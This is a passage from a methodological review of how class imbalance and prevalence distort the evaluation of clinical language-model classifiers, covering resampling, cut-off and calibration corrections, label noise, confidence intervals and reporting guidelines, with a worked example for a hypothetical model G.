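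However, "mesioangular" was the first of the six options in the prompt. Erturk and colleagues always listed the options in the same order, and they acknowledge that they didn't test others. The services may have chosen "mesioangular" because it came first, or because of general knowledge, since dentists usually describe it as the most common type of impaction. Shuffling the options would help to distinguish between these explanations.

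### Scoring the same labels at several prevalences

If a model with fixed weights reads one record at a time, an evaluator can test the effect of prevalence without rerunning the model. The evaluator draws many random subsets of the labelled cases, with 5%, 20% and 50% high-risk patients for example, and scores each one. Recall for each class and AUROC should stay the same apart from random variation, while accuracy, precision and F1 should change as the formulas predict. Any other result points to a mistake in the scoring or sampling. If each prompt holds several records, the evaluator has to rerun the model, because a different mix of records in the prompt can change the labels.

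The formulas can also replace the sampling. *An open-source, configurable machine learning pipeline for predicting blood culture outcomes* recalculates its scores at prevalences from 5% to 15% while keeping sensitivity and specificity fixed. Precision can change a lot with prevalence. In *Conversational speech for respiratory triage in primary care*, one classifier with a sensitivity of 72.2% and a specificity of 63.5% had a precision of 67.5% on a balanced test set. At 5% prevalence, its precision would be about 9%.

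The blood-culture paper warns that such recalculations don't replace tests in other populations. Resampling changes how many high-risk patients are in the test set, but it can't add kinds of patient missing from the data. Hosseininasab and Shugan (2026), in *Learning Under Localized Minority Imbalance*, give the example of people with severe depression, who in some groups may be less likely to answer questions about their mood. When the researchers removed rare cases unevenly from data tables in simulations with conventional models, tests on held-out cases from the same incomplete data gave misleading results. Only outside evidence, such as another cohort or longer follow-up, can reveal the gap.

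### A fall in AUROC at a ratio of 1:5

In *Benchmarking retrieval-augmented large language models in biomedical NLP*, Li, Zhan and colleagues (2025) tested systems that search labelled training data for similar examples and add them to the prompt. In one experiment, they built datasets with positive-to-negative ratios of 1:1 and 1:5 and ran Llama-2 13B, a 2023 model, on two tasks. In Ade-corpus-v2, the model decides whether a sentence describes a harmful drug effect. In SemClass, it decides whether a sentence supports a stated relation, such as nitrous acid inhibiting a protein.

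| Dataset | Ratio | Micro F1 | Reported AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ade-corpus-v2 | 1:1 | 93.4 | 93.91 |
| Ade-corpus-v2 | 1:5 | 93.6 | 92.58 |
| SemClass | 1:1 | 66.5 | 67.40 |
| SemClass | 1:5 | 48.5 | 51.75 |

A change in the test set's class proportions could explain the fall in SemClass micro F1, which equals accuracy here. It would not explain the fall of almost 16 points in AUROC, because adding negatives of the same kind changes AUROC only by chance. That fall means that the model answered differently or that the cases within each class were different.

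The published scores indicate that the model answered differently at 1:1 and 1:5. Both SemClass rows are consistent with the same test set of 600 items, 321 positive and 279 negative. At 1:1, the model labelled 230 items positive, 175 of them correctly. At 1:5, it labelled only 22 positive, 17 of them correctly, and its accuracy was below the 53.5% it would have reached by labelling every item positive. The ratio must therefore have applied to the training data, not the test set. Li and colleagues present the experiment as a study of how sampling affects evaluation, but they too attribute the drop in performance to a class being underrepresented in training.

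The AUROC reported on SemClass equals the average of sensitivity and specificity, so it is actually balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy can fall when the decision boundary moves, even if the model ranks the cases the same way, so a lower value doesn't show that the model lost its ability to tell the classes apart.

The threshold formula for skewed training data accounts for almost all of the change. If the model's scores follow bell curves of equal spread, changing the training ratio from 1:1 to 1:5 would alone lower sensitivity from 54.5% to about 6% and raise specificity from 80.3% to about 99%. The observed values at 1:5 were 5.3% and 98.2%. The model may have ranked the items nearly as well as before, and an AUROC calculated from its probabilities would have shown whether it did. The classes in Ade-corpus-v2 are much easier to separate, so a similar threshold shift would change few labels.

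### Orthopaedic notes in three languages

In *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives*, Ali, Li and colleagues (2026) compared a balanced test set with one at natural prevalence. They sorted English, Hindi and Punjabi notes from a hospital in Pakistan into six classes: spinal, musculoskeletal, bone, hip, other and unknown. The balanced set had 1,000 notes per class in each language. The natural set had about 45,000 notes per language. Its most common class was hip problems in English and Hindi, and spinal problems in Punjabi.

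Three older language models with about 7 billion parameters classified the notes zero-shot, using the same prompt in both settings. Each cell below shows accuracy, then average recall.

| Model | Language | Balanced set | Natural prevalence | Majority-class baseline at natural prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | English | 25.6% / 0.26 | 65.5% / 0.69 | 53.9% |
| DeepSeek | Hindi | 31.4% / 0.31 | 65.2% / 0.66 | 53.9% |
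| DeepSeek | Punjabi | 22.3% / 0.22 | 55.6% / 0.57 | 56.4% |
| Mistral | English | 27.4% / 0.27 | 53.8% / 0.56 | 53.9% |
| Mistral | Hindi | 19.1% / 0.19 | 49.5% / 0.55 | 53.9% |
| Mistral | Punjabi | 19.7% / 0.19 | 47.4% / 0.44 | 56.4% |
| Zephyr | English | 19.2% / 0.19 | 58.3% / 0.61 | 53.9% |
| Zephyr | Hindi | 20.3% / 0.20 | 58.4% / 0.60 | 53.9% |
| Zephyr | Punjabi | 20.3% / 0.20 | 59.1% / 0.61 | 56.4% |

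The models seem far more accurate at natural prevalence, but a classifier could achieve much of that accuracy without reading the notes. Mistral scored below the baseline in all three languages, and Zephyr scored at most 4.5 percentage points above it.

DeepSeek's average recall in English rose from 0.26 on the imbalanced notes to 0.69 on the balanced notes. Prevalence can't explain this rise, because a model with fixed weights and a fixed prompt should have about the same average recall on both sets if the balanced notes are a random selection from each class. The notes, the processing of the replies or the scoring must have differed in some way that the article doesn't explain, so the comparison can't measure the effect of class imbalance.

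Zephyr's scores on the balanced set also point to a problem. They are identical in Hindi and Punjabi, and they match what a model would score by giving every note the same label in a test with five classes of roughly equal size. But Ali and colleagues describe six equal classes, and a constant label would then be 16.7% accurate, not 20.3%. A table of the share of notes Zephyr assigned to each class would show whether it gave only one answer and whether the scoring omitted a class.

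The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of prevalence for the study's fine-tuned models either, because Ali and colleagues trained them separately for each setting, with more than seven times as many notes at natural prevalence. Comparing accuracy across languages at natural prevalence can also mislead, because a model that always answered "hip" would be 53.9% accurate in English and 4.7% in Punjabi.

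### Empty records, reordered labels and paraphrased prompts

An evaluator can look for a default answer by submitting a record with no clinical content and requiring a label. Reif and Schwartz describe several such inputs, including "N/A", an empty string, and random words drawn from the task's texts. For a patient record, the evaluator could keep the headings and replace every value with "not recorded".

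*Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026) removed the patient's sex from cases written by clinicians but kept the symptoms, then required four models to answer "male" or "female" in one word. The answers therefore reflect which sex each model associates with a disease as well as any general default toward one sex.

The result of an empty-record test needs careful interpretation because the right default is the base rate, not an even split. If 5% of a clinic's patients are high risk, a model given only this fact should give a probability of 5%. An empty record may not be neutral either, since the larger models that Kobayashi and colleagues tested seemed to treat missing measurements as a bad sign. There is also evidence that the default poorly predicts behaviour on real cases. When Reif and Schwartz adjusted models using their answers to inputs such as "N/A", performance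 barely improved, and bias increased in instruction-tuned models.

Reordering or renaming the labels separates a preference for a position or a word from a preference for a class. Suppose a model labels 60% of patients high risk when "high risk" is option A and 40% when it is option B. The placement shifts the share by about 10 percentage points in either direction, and the average of 50% is the better figure to compare with the true share. If the share is 60% in both versions, the preference is for the class rather than the option. The evaluator has to vary the letter and the position independently to separate their effects.

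Paraphrasing the prompt shows whether a bias depends on one wording. *Trajectory-Guided Steering* (2026), which proposes a way to correct clinical classifications, includes a good example. The original prompt addresses a medical expert analysing patient records, and the paraphrase addresses a physician reviewing patient charts. Both allow the answers "Yes", "No" and "Questionable" and define them in almost the same way. A paraphrase that changes a definition, or adds that most patients recover, would change the task.

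Paraphrasing the prompt can change the result greatly. Two models passed Liu and colleagues' mirror test for stated costs with one phrasing and failed it with two others. If the predicted share is 20% with one wording and 60% with another, neither figure alone describes the model's bias. The evaluator should also repeat the unchanged prompt several times, because some of the variation may come from the randomness of text generation.

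### Few rare cases

A test set of 200 patients contains only ten high-risk patients at 5% prevalence. If a model detects nine of them, its sensitivity is 90%, but the usual textbook interval, based on a normal distribution, runs from 71% to an impossible 109%. *Position* (2025), a paper on small evaluations of language models, found that such intervals fail badly on small samples and recommends Wilson or Bayesian ones. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also chose the Wilson interval for results with two possible outcomes. With x successes in n cases and r = x/n, its 95% limits are:

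[r + z²/(2n) ± z × √(r(1−r)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

If a model correctly identifies nine of ten high-risk patients, the 95% Wilson interval for its sensitivity is 60% to 98%, and the more cautious exact interval is 55% to 99.7%. The model might therefore miss four in ten high-risk patients or almost none. If it identifies 90 of 100, the Wilson interval narrows to 83–94%, but finding 100 high-risk patients takes a sample of about 2,000 at 5% prevalence and 10,000 at 1%. Running the model again on the same ten patients measures its consistency but adds no information about other patients.

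A recall of zero is just as uncertain. The five dental chatbots recognised none of the nine teeth that tilt backward and none of the six inverted ones. The exact confidence intervals for recall extend to 33.6% and 45.9%, so these results alone can't show that the chatbots never recognise these classes.

### Errors in the reference labels

Mistakes in the reference labels can make an accurate model look biased. Researchers increasingly use language models to extract these labels from radiology reports, so Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025) simulated the effect of label errors in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*. They created 10,000 cases at several prevalences and scored diagnostic models against labels with a sensitivity and specificity of 90% to 100%.

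Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 patients are ill and that the diagnostic model is perfect. Labels with perfect sensitivity but 90% specificity mark all 1,000 ill patients as ill, along with 900 healthy ones. The model agrees with only 1,000 of these 1,900 labels, so its apparent sensitivity is 53%. (The abstract gives this result for a specificity of 95%, but the article's results section gives it for 90%. At 95%, the apparent sensitivity would be 69%.)

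The effect reverses when 9,000 of the 10,000 patients are ill. False positives in the labels then have little effect, but labels with 90% sensitivity mark 900 ill patients as healthy. The perfect model's apparent specificity falls to 53%, because only 1,000 of the 1,900 patients labeled healthy really are.

| Prevalence | Error in the labels | Ill according to the labels | Ill according to the perfect model | Apparent bias |
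|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Specificity of 90% | 19% | 10% | Too few positive labels |
| 90% | Sensitivity of 90% | 81% | 90% | Too many positive labels |

In both cases, the perfect model appears to favour the majority class, and McNemar's test would almost certainly confirm this false result. Adding more patients would make the conclusion look stronger but would not correct the error.

Chavoshi and colleagues assume that errors in the labels are independent of errors in the diagnostic model's output. If two language models misread the same ambiguous phrase in the same way, this assumption fails and the apparent scores can be too high.

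The remedy is to recheck a sample of the reference labels. *Evaluating Encoder and Decoder Models for Extended Clinical Concept Recognition* did this for 200 Japanese case reports and found that 8 (4%) needed at least one correction. *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models* had no notes labelled independently by two people, so it couldn't measure how often its human labellers disagreed.

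Even a low rate of label errors can distort a model's measured sensitivity when the high-risk class is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients are high risk and the labels wrongly mark 4% of the other 950 as high risk. That adds 38 false cases, so a perfect model would identify only 50 of the 88 patients labelled high risk, an apparent sensitivity of 57%. The evaluator should therefore recheck separate samples of the cases labelled high risk and those labelled low risk. Rechecking only the cases where the model disagrees with the label would correct the label errors that count against the model but miss those the model shares.

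## Ways to correct the bias and what they cost

If a model ranks patients well but labels too many or too few of them as high risk, the easiest correction is to move its cut-off. This requires a probability for each patient, but no change to the model.

### Moving the cut-off

Lowering the cut-off raises sensitivity and lowers specificity but leaves AUROC unchanged. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) trained a logistic regression on data from 2,695 women with a tumour in or near the ovary, which was malignant in 19.2% of them. With a cut-off of 50%, the model had a sensitivity of 31% and a specificity of 96%. With a cut-off of 19.2%, both were roughly 70–78%.

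The same correction can work for a language model. *Calibrate Before Use* shows a sentiment prompt for which GPT-3 gave too many positive labels at a cut-off of 50%. Raising the cut-off to 68% would have made the model 94% accurate. This is a best case because the researchers used the correct answers to choose the cut-off.

A cut-off tuned on one population may not suit another. In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) trained neural networks on 30 medical image tasks and tested them on increasingly imbalanced data. Cut-offs tuned on balanced development data were no longer the best once the class proportions changed. Moving the cut-off also does little for a model whose probabilities are all close to 0 or 1, as gpt-oss-120b's were after it had reasoned.

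### Correcting probabilities for a new prevalence

If a model's probabilities are calibrated at one prevalence, a hospital can convert them to another:

corrected odds = original odds × [new prevalence / (1 − new prevalence)] / [old prevalence / (1 − old prevalence)]

Suppose a clinic where 5% of patients are high risk wants to use a model calibrated for a hospital where 20% are. The prior odds fall from 0.25 to 0.053, so the clinic multiplies every patient's odds by 0.21. For a patient with an original risk of 30%, the odds fall from 0.43 to 0.09, which is a risk of 8.3%. If a missed case is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 9.1%, so this patient's label changes from high to low risk. The clinic could get the same labels by keeping the original probabilities and raising the cut-off to 32%.

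The formula assumes that only the proportions of the classes change and the patients within each class stay the same. Godau and colleagues argue that this is reasonable when the disease causes the findings, as a tumour causes a shadow on a scan, provided the equipment and the form of the disease don't change.

The assumption is less safe when the findings are causes of the outcome. Suppose a model predicts death from age, and a clinic has fewer deaths only because its patients are younger. A 75-year-old there has the same risk as a 75-year-old elsewhere, so lowering that patient's estimated risk would be a mistake. This situation is called covariate shift. The mix of findings changes, but the probability of the outcome given those findings does not (*A generalized approach to label shift*, 2025).

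Godau and colleagues recalibrated their networks using the expected prevalence, which kept calibration error close to zero even when the classes differed tenfold in size. It also reduced the average penalty for errors by 25% compared with no recalibration. The correction still worked when the assumed prevalence was slightly wrong. But they created the imbalance by sampling from the same images, which guaranteed that the patients within each class stayed the same.

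### Models with no known starting prevalence

A zero-shot model has no old prevalence to put in the formula. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) substitutes the implicit prior, which is the average probability the model gives each class over a set of unlabelled cases. To estimate the prevalence in a new population, the method starts with the implicit prior, corrects every case's probabilities, and takes the average of the corrected probabilities as the next estimate. It repeats the correction and averaging until the estimate stops changing.

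They tested this on Jev, a commercial model released in September 2026 that returns probabilities over a list of options instead of writing text. On simulated shifts, the correction reduced Jev's calibration error by 2.7 percentage points for financial sentiment and 1.8 points for hate speech, the two tasks with the largest initial error. It had no significant effect on the other three tasks. Recalibration with labelled data reduced the error much more.

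None of the five datasets was clinical. *Jev in Medicine* (2026) notes that clinical cases involve multi-step reasoning, numerical data and irrelevant findings, all of which Jev's developer lists as weaknesses.

The method also can't remove a bias the model had from the start, because it only corrects for changes in the population. If a model gives a clinic's patients an average risk of 30% when only 5% are high risk, its implicit prior is 30%, and applying the method to those same patients changes nothing.

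To correct that preference, the clinic needs to know what share of its patients are high risk. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) adds a constant to every patient's log-odds, chosen so that the average predicted risk in a pilot sample equals the share of those patients who had the outcome. The only outcome data the calculation uses is that share, so a reliable local prevalence figure would also work. But for an outcome such as death within two years, the clinic has to wait for the result or use old records.

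A constant shift fixes the average but not overconfidence. If a model's log-odds are three times too large, the clinic also has to divide them by three, and it needs individually labelled cases to find that number. With enough labels, it could train a classifier instead. In the tests by Iqbal and colleagues, a fine-tuned DeBERTa model, a variant of BERT, overtook Jev on hate speech with 100–250 labelled examples. On one task that involved sorting users' requests, it did not clearly overtake Jev even with about 15,000.

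### Subtracting a model's default answer

Several methods estimate a model's bias from its answer to an input with no content. *Calibrate Before Use* introduced the original version, contextual calibration. With a prompt containing one negative and one positive film review, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive. The method divides each class's probability by the probability that class received for "N/A", then rescales the results to sum to one. A review with a 60% probability of being positive drops to 48%, which changes its label to negative. With two classes, this is the same as raising the cut-off for a positive label from 50% to 61.8%.

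The method improved accuracy by up to 30 percentage points on some tasks, but it assumes that the right default is an even split. Suppose a clinical model's default is also 61.8% high risk, and it gives a patient a 90% probability of being high risk. Contextual calibration lowers this to 85%. If 5% of the clinic's patients are high risk, the prevalence formula lowers it to 23%. The formula assumes that the model's answer to "N/A" is the prevalence built into its estimates, which is doubtful given how little such corrections helped in Reif and Schwartz's tests.

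One reason may be that "N/A" does not resemble the texts a model classifies. In *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023) give the example of a model that classifies patients as "sick" or "healthy". Medical descriptions are mostly about people with health problems, so ordinary medical words could push the model toward "sick" whatever the record contains. They did not test this on patients, but they found a similar effect with hate speech. GPT-J gave "hate" and "neutral" about equal probability when given random English words, but it gave "hate" a probability of 95% when the random words came from the hate speech dataset.

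Domain-context calibration averages the label probabilities the model gives for 20 strings of random words from the texts to be classified, then divides its probabilities for each text by that average. On three datasets of tweets, GPT-J's zero-shot macro-F1 was 56.0 without correction, 30.9 with contextual calibration and 65.9 with domain-context calibration.

Dividing by the default answer could remove real differences between clinical records along with the bias. For example, notes from an intensive-care unit contain more words about severe illness than notes from a general practice, partly because the patients are sicker.

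These methods also need extra queries for each new prompt when the demonstrations change from case to case, because each prompt has its own default answer. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (Tan, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that avoids these queries. It records the probabilities the model gives the possible labels just before reading each demonstration's true label. Labels with low probabilities are surprising and tend to shift the model's later predictions more. A small neural network, trained on labelled cases, turns the sequence of surprises into an adjustment for each class.

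The new method raised average accuracy on eight non-clinical datasets from 74.1% to 78.7% for a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters, and from 77.4% to 81.0% for the 7-billion-parameter version. Contextual calibration, repeated for every prompt, reduced the smaller model's accuracy by 1.3 points. The new method needs token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. Because it learns from labelled cases, it would presumably also learn their class proportions, so a clinic would have to train it on a representative sample of its own patients.

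### When the interface returns only a label

If the model's probabilities are unavailable, an evaluator can ask it to state a percentage, or sample several answers and use the share that are "high risk". The evaluator can also change the prompt, for instance by stating how serious each type of error is, adding written risk criteria, or choosing examples with the same mix of labels as the target population. Each version of the prompt gives a new operating point, which the evaluator has to measure on labelled patients.

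If the labels themselves can't be improved, it is still possible to correct the total. With a known sensitivity and specificity:

estimated prevalence = (share labelled high risk − (1 − Sp)) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Model B, from the example of 1,000 patients at the start, had a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 31.4%. It labelled 70% of patients high risk, and from that share the formula gives the true prevalence of 5%. If it labelled 75% high risk at another clinic, the formula would give 23%. Because a small change in the share changes the estimate so much, sampling error with 1,000 patients makes the estimate uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way. The formula also doesn't show which high-risk labels are wrong.

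Predicted labels can at least show that a correction is out of date. In *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), a chi-squared test on these labels detected changes in class proportions that every other detector missed. A clinic that sees such a change would still have to check whether its patients changed or the provider updated the model.

### Resampling and reweighting the training data

Researchers who train or fine-tune a model can change the class balance it learns from. Undersampling discards random cases from the larger class, and oversampling duplicates cases from the smaller one. SMOTE creates synthetic cases that lie between similar real ones. Reweighting leaves the data unchanged but makes errors on the smaller class count more in the training loss.

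All of these can raise sensitivity at a cut-off of 50%, but they also make the rare class look common in the training data. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues tested the three resampling methods, and on the ovarian tumour data AUROC was 0.79–0.80 with or without them. Resampling raised sensitivity about as much as moving the cut-off did, but it made calibration much worse. The calibration intercept, the constant that must be added to the predicted log-odds to make them right on average, was close to 0 without resampling and between −1.32 and −1.50 with it.

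The prevalence formula predicts this error. Balancing data with 19.2% malignant tumours multiplies the odds of malignancy by 4.2, and undoing this would require an intercept of −1.44. A woman with an average risk of 19% would receive an estimate of 50%. At risk cut-offs of 30% or more, using the resampled models to decide whom to operate on would have been worse than operating on nobody.

Van den Goorbergh and colleagues also ran simulations in which 1% of patients had the outcome. Resampling produced intercepts of −4.5 or lower, and the formula gives −4.6. Adjusting the intercept afterwards brought it back to about 0, but undersampling often also lowered AUROC because it discards most of the data. Both parts of the study used only logistic regression.

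The larger study by Andersen and colleagues covered ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients and eight types of model, including neural networks but no language models. Balancing the classes typically changed AUROC by 0.01 or less but raised the Brier score by 0.029 to 0.080, depending on the method. Andersen and colleagues also cite simulations by Carriero and colleagues (2025), in which standard recalibration could not fully undo the harm from balancing.

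The one exception was low blood sugar in intensive care, where undersampling raised a random forest's AUROC from 0.88 to 0.91. But its Brier score worsened from 0.016 to 0.118, and its AUPRC fell from 0.22 to 0.19. One of the ten comparisons looks faulty. The supposedly uncorrected model for cardiovascular death had a Brier score of 0.201, whereas predicting the average risk for everyone would score about 0.03, so its training may already have included a correction for imbalance.

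### Evidence in favour of oversampling and reweighting

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) reach a more favourable conclusion in *A Systematic Evaluation of Imbalance Handling Methods in Biomedical Binary Classification*. They tested seven types of model on intensive-care deaths, sentences about adverse drug effects and bone X-rays. They conclude that oversampling and reweighting help complex models, that undersampling and SMOTE worsen performance, and that direct metric optimisation, which trains a model to maximise an approximation of F1, helps mainly with text and images.

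BERT, which they fine-tuned on the drug sentences, was the only pretrained language model. About 9% of the sentences described an adverse effect.

| BERT trained with | F1 | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.743 | 0.970 | 0.800 |
| Undersampling | 0.720 | 0.960 | 0.727 |
| Oversampling | 0.780 | 0.953 | 0.783 |
| Reweighting | 0.758 | 0.971 | 0.810 |
| Direct F1 optimisation | 0.781 | 0.900 | 0.737 |

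The two methods with the highest F1 made the ranking worse. Their F1 gain of almost 0.04 is also only slightly larger than the standard deviation of about 0.03 across the five runs on the original data. Oversampling raised F1 in four of the six models more complex than logistic regression, and reweighting raised it in three, often by less than 0.01.

The X-ray results are also weak evidence about performance on imbalanced data. The paper reports five normal test images for each abnormal one, but the published accuracy, sensitivity and specificity are possible together only if about 48% of the images were abnormal.

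This study contradicts the other two less than it seems to. Chen, Su and colleagues chose each model's cut-off to maximise F1 and did not measure calibration, so their models' probabilities could be badly inflated. All three studies found that undersampling generally did not help, and neither of the two that tested logistic regression separately found a benefit for that model. It is unclear whether oversampling or reweighting helps large pretrained models separate the classes better. None of the three studies tested a fine-tuned generative model. The closest evidence comes from the anaesthetic-risk study, in which reweighting and synthetic cases did not improve overall scores.

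Reweighting is clearly useful for a fine-tuned model that will return only a label. In an otherwise well-calibrated model, counting each high-risk case 10 times in the loss has the same effect as lowering the cut-off from 50% to 9.1%, which is the right cut-off if a missed case is 10 times as bad as a false alarm. Balancing the classes at 5% prevalence implies a weight of 19, which treats a missed case as 19 times as bad as a false alarm, whether or not anyone thinks it is that serious. Changing the weight later requires retraining the model.

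### A second model that corrects the first

In *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction*, Bulgakov and Turchin (2026) leave the language model unchanged and train a second model to find its mistakes. The language model, a small reasoning model called DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, works zero-shot, writing out its reasoning about a text and then giving a label. A logistic regression then uses the words of the text and the reasoning to predict whether the label is correct, and the system reverses any label predicted to be wrong.

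The correction was tested on three tasks: predicting cardiac arrest in hospital, readmission within 30 days, and consumer complaints that end in a payment. The reported gains are very large. For cardiac arrest, precision rose from 0.8% to 70.2% and recall from 42.5% to 88.5%. But the number of truly positive cases, which can be calculated from accuracy, precision and recall, changes after the correction.

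| | Complaints | Readmission | Cardiac arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated prevalence | 21.5% | 22.4% | 2.3% |
| Prevalence implied by uncorrected scores | 22% | 22% | 0.5% |
| Prevalence implied by corrected scores | 35% | 34% | 20% |
| Positive labels before correction | about 530 | about 250 | about 450 |
| Positive labels after correction | about 530 | about 250 | about 450 |
| Accuracy before correction | 67.6% | 73.1% | 74.7% |
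| Accuracy after correction | 72.2% | 68.2% | 90.2% |
| Majority-class baseline at stated prevalence | 78.5% | 77.6% | 97.7% |

These figures use a cut-off of 0.5 for the correction in the first two tasks and 0.7 for cardiac arrest. A correction can change a model's labels but not how many patients had a cardiac arrest, so the change in that number probably comes from an error in the paper's correction rule. The rule turns true positives into false positives and false negatives into true negatives, which reverses the patient's true outcome instead of the model's label. Reversing the label for a patient who had an arrest should turn a true positive into a false negative. The number of positive labels did not change, which suggests that Bulgakov and Turchin used the published rule to calculate the scores.

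For cardiac arrest, the corrected scores imply about 316 correctly predicted arrests, but at the stated prevalence the whole test set would contain only about 41. The gains in precision and recall were therefore not measured at the original prevalence and don't show that the method works. The same applies to the claimed cost savings of up to 60%, which Bulgakov and Turchin calculated from those scores.

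The original prevalence of cardiac arrest is unclear. Bulgakov and Turchin removed some of the patients without an arrest but still give a prevalence of about 2%. The uncorrected scores don't fit a prevalence of 2.3% either, because they would require more than 2,000 positive labels among 1,787 patients.

The error does not affect accuracy, because reversing either the label or the outcome changes whether the two match. After correction, accuracy fell for readmission and was still below the majority-class baseline in all three tasks. The logistic regression learns from thousands of labelled texts, so it could have been trained to predict the outcome directly. The study did not test this, and only that comparison would show whether the language model's reasoning adds anything.

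## What an evaluation should report

The error in Bulgakov and Turchin's correction was found only because accuracy, precision and recall together determine how many true cases a test set contains. Readers shouldn't have to do this arithmetic. Confusion matrices would have shown immediately that the number of cardiac arrests had changed, and that the bleeding study tested its clinical score and its language models on different mixes of patients. Current guidelines cover much of what readers need to judge class bias, but none covers all of it.

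### What the guidelines cover

Three of the four relevant guidelines are checklists for authors. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, list 27 main items for studies that develop or test clinical prediction models. They did not consider large language models, but they expect many of the principles to carry over. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) adapts that list to language models. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) covers studies of how accurately an AI system detects a condition. *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* gives the wording of the items.

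The fourth guideline, *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), is for people who appraise studies. Its questions help them judge how well researchers developed a model and whether its published scores are likely to be biased. The table shows what each guideline covers, with item numbers in brackets.

| Topic | TRIPOD+AI | TRIPOD-LLM | STARD-AI | PROBAST+AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome frequency | Numbers with and without the outcome (20a); outcome events in each analysis (21) | Numbers with and without the outcome or label (16a); outcome events in each analysis (16d) | Whether the data match the distribution expected in use (28) | Whether the dataset is representative (1.3) |
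| Class imbalance | Reasons for any imbalance method, how it worked, and any recalibration (13) | Handling of imbalanced data (5e) | No separate item | Recalibration after an imbalance method (development, 4.4); testing on uncorrected data (evaluation, 4.4) |
| Calibration | An example of a performance measure (12e) | Not named | Not named | An example of appropriate evaluation (4.7) |
| Cut-offs | Development studies only (15) | Origin of probabilities and thresholds (6e) | Definition and rationale; pre-specified or exploratory (15c) | Not named |
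| Confusion matrix | Not named | Not named | Cross tabulation against the reference standard (30) | Not named |
| Confidence intervals | Required (23a) | Not named | Required (31) | Not named |
| Prompt | Not named | Prompt engineering and settings (6c); prompt design and data (9a, 9b) | Not named | Not named |
| Unusable answers | Not named | Initial and post-processed output (6d) | Handling of indeterminate results (19) | Not named |

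The TRIPOD+AI item on cut-offs applies only to studies that develop a model, so it exempts researchers who test an existing chatbot. This gap is important for language models because a chatbot's one-word answers depend on an unstated cut-off. TRIPOD-LLM closes the gap for classification and outcome prediction.

TRIPOD-LLM also has gaps. It requires authors to report performance on the metrics they specified in advance, so a study that specified only accuracy could satisfy that item. Its items on prompts cover how authors designed and selected them but don't explicitly require the prompts' full text. No item requires authors to state the prevalence in the setting where they expect the model to be used, although Gallifant and colleagues recognise that a general language model may not have learned that prevalence. A panel meets every three months to consider changes to the checklist, so authors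 should check the latest version.

An author could fill most of these gaps by combining the checklists. STARD-AI covers the confusion matrix and the handling of indeterminate results, TRIPOD-LLM covers the details of the prompt, and TRIPOD+AI covers calibration and confidence intervals. None of them guarantees a sound study, because they address reporting rather than study design.

### What studies report now

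Reviews suggest that many studies fall short of these guidelines. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology*, a review of 23 studies, applied the TRIPOD-LLM checklist and found that dataset descriptions were frequently incomplete and prompting details were often missing. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, a review of radiology research, attributes inconsistent reporting to a lack of standard guidelines. It adds that guidelines for earlier kinds of AI don't account for the fact that a language model can give different answers to the same input.

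Sakai and Lam found that all 65 studies in their review used accuracy-related measures. But broad categories like "accuracy-related measures" and "dataset characteristics" don't show how many studies left out the class counts or the confusion matrix.

Authors have many alternatives to a single accuracy or F1 score. Van Calster and colleagues reviewed 32 measures, and 17 met both of their criteria. But calibration and AUROC require graded scores, so a study that collects only labels from the model can't report either.

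### A minimum report

The most useful single item to report is the full confusion matrix, with one row for each true class and one column for each possible answer, including "no usable answer". Readers can use it to calculate the class counts, the majority-class baseline, the recall and precision of each class, and the share of patients assigned to each class, and to run the statistical tests of class bias. Authors should still report the main results, with confidence intervals, because few readers will calculate them.

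Along with the confusion matrix, authors should report the prompt, the number of patients in each class before they balanced the data, and how they scored refusals. They should also report how serious they assumed false positives and false negatives to be, and the prevalence where people will use the model, since the matrix shows none of this information.

Suppose a clinic wants to use a hypothetical language model, model G, to predict which patients will need an unplanned hospital admission within 30 days. About 3% of its patients do. The evaluators have records from 5,000 patients at another hospital, 200 of whom needed admission. They keep all 200 and draw 200 of the others at random, which gives this confusion matrix:

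| | Labelled high risk | Labelled low risk | No usable answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truly high risk | 174 | 20 | 6 | 200 |
| Truly low risk | 36 | 160 | 4 | 200 |

The clinic plans to have a nurse review every patient the model labels high risk and every patient it gives no usable answer for. The evaluators therefore count the ten unusable answers as high risk. The next table gives the resulting scores, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The figures for the clinic assume that sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

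| | Balanced test set | Clinic with 3% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Majority-class baseline | 50% | 97% |
| Accuracy | 85% | 80% |
| True share at high risk | 50% | 3% |
| Share counted as high risk | 55% | 22% |
| Sensitivity (recall, high risk) | 90% (85–93%) | 90% |
| Specificity (recall, low risk) | 80% (74–85%) | 80% |
| Precision of high-risk labels | 82% (76–86%) | 12% (10–16%) |
| Precision of low-risk labels | 89% (83–93%) | 99.6% (99.4–99.7%) |

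The remaining items need only a few lines:

| Item | Entry for model G |
|---|---|
| Class counts before balancing | 200 high risk, 4,800 low risk |
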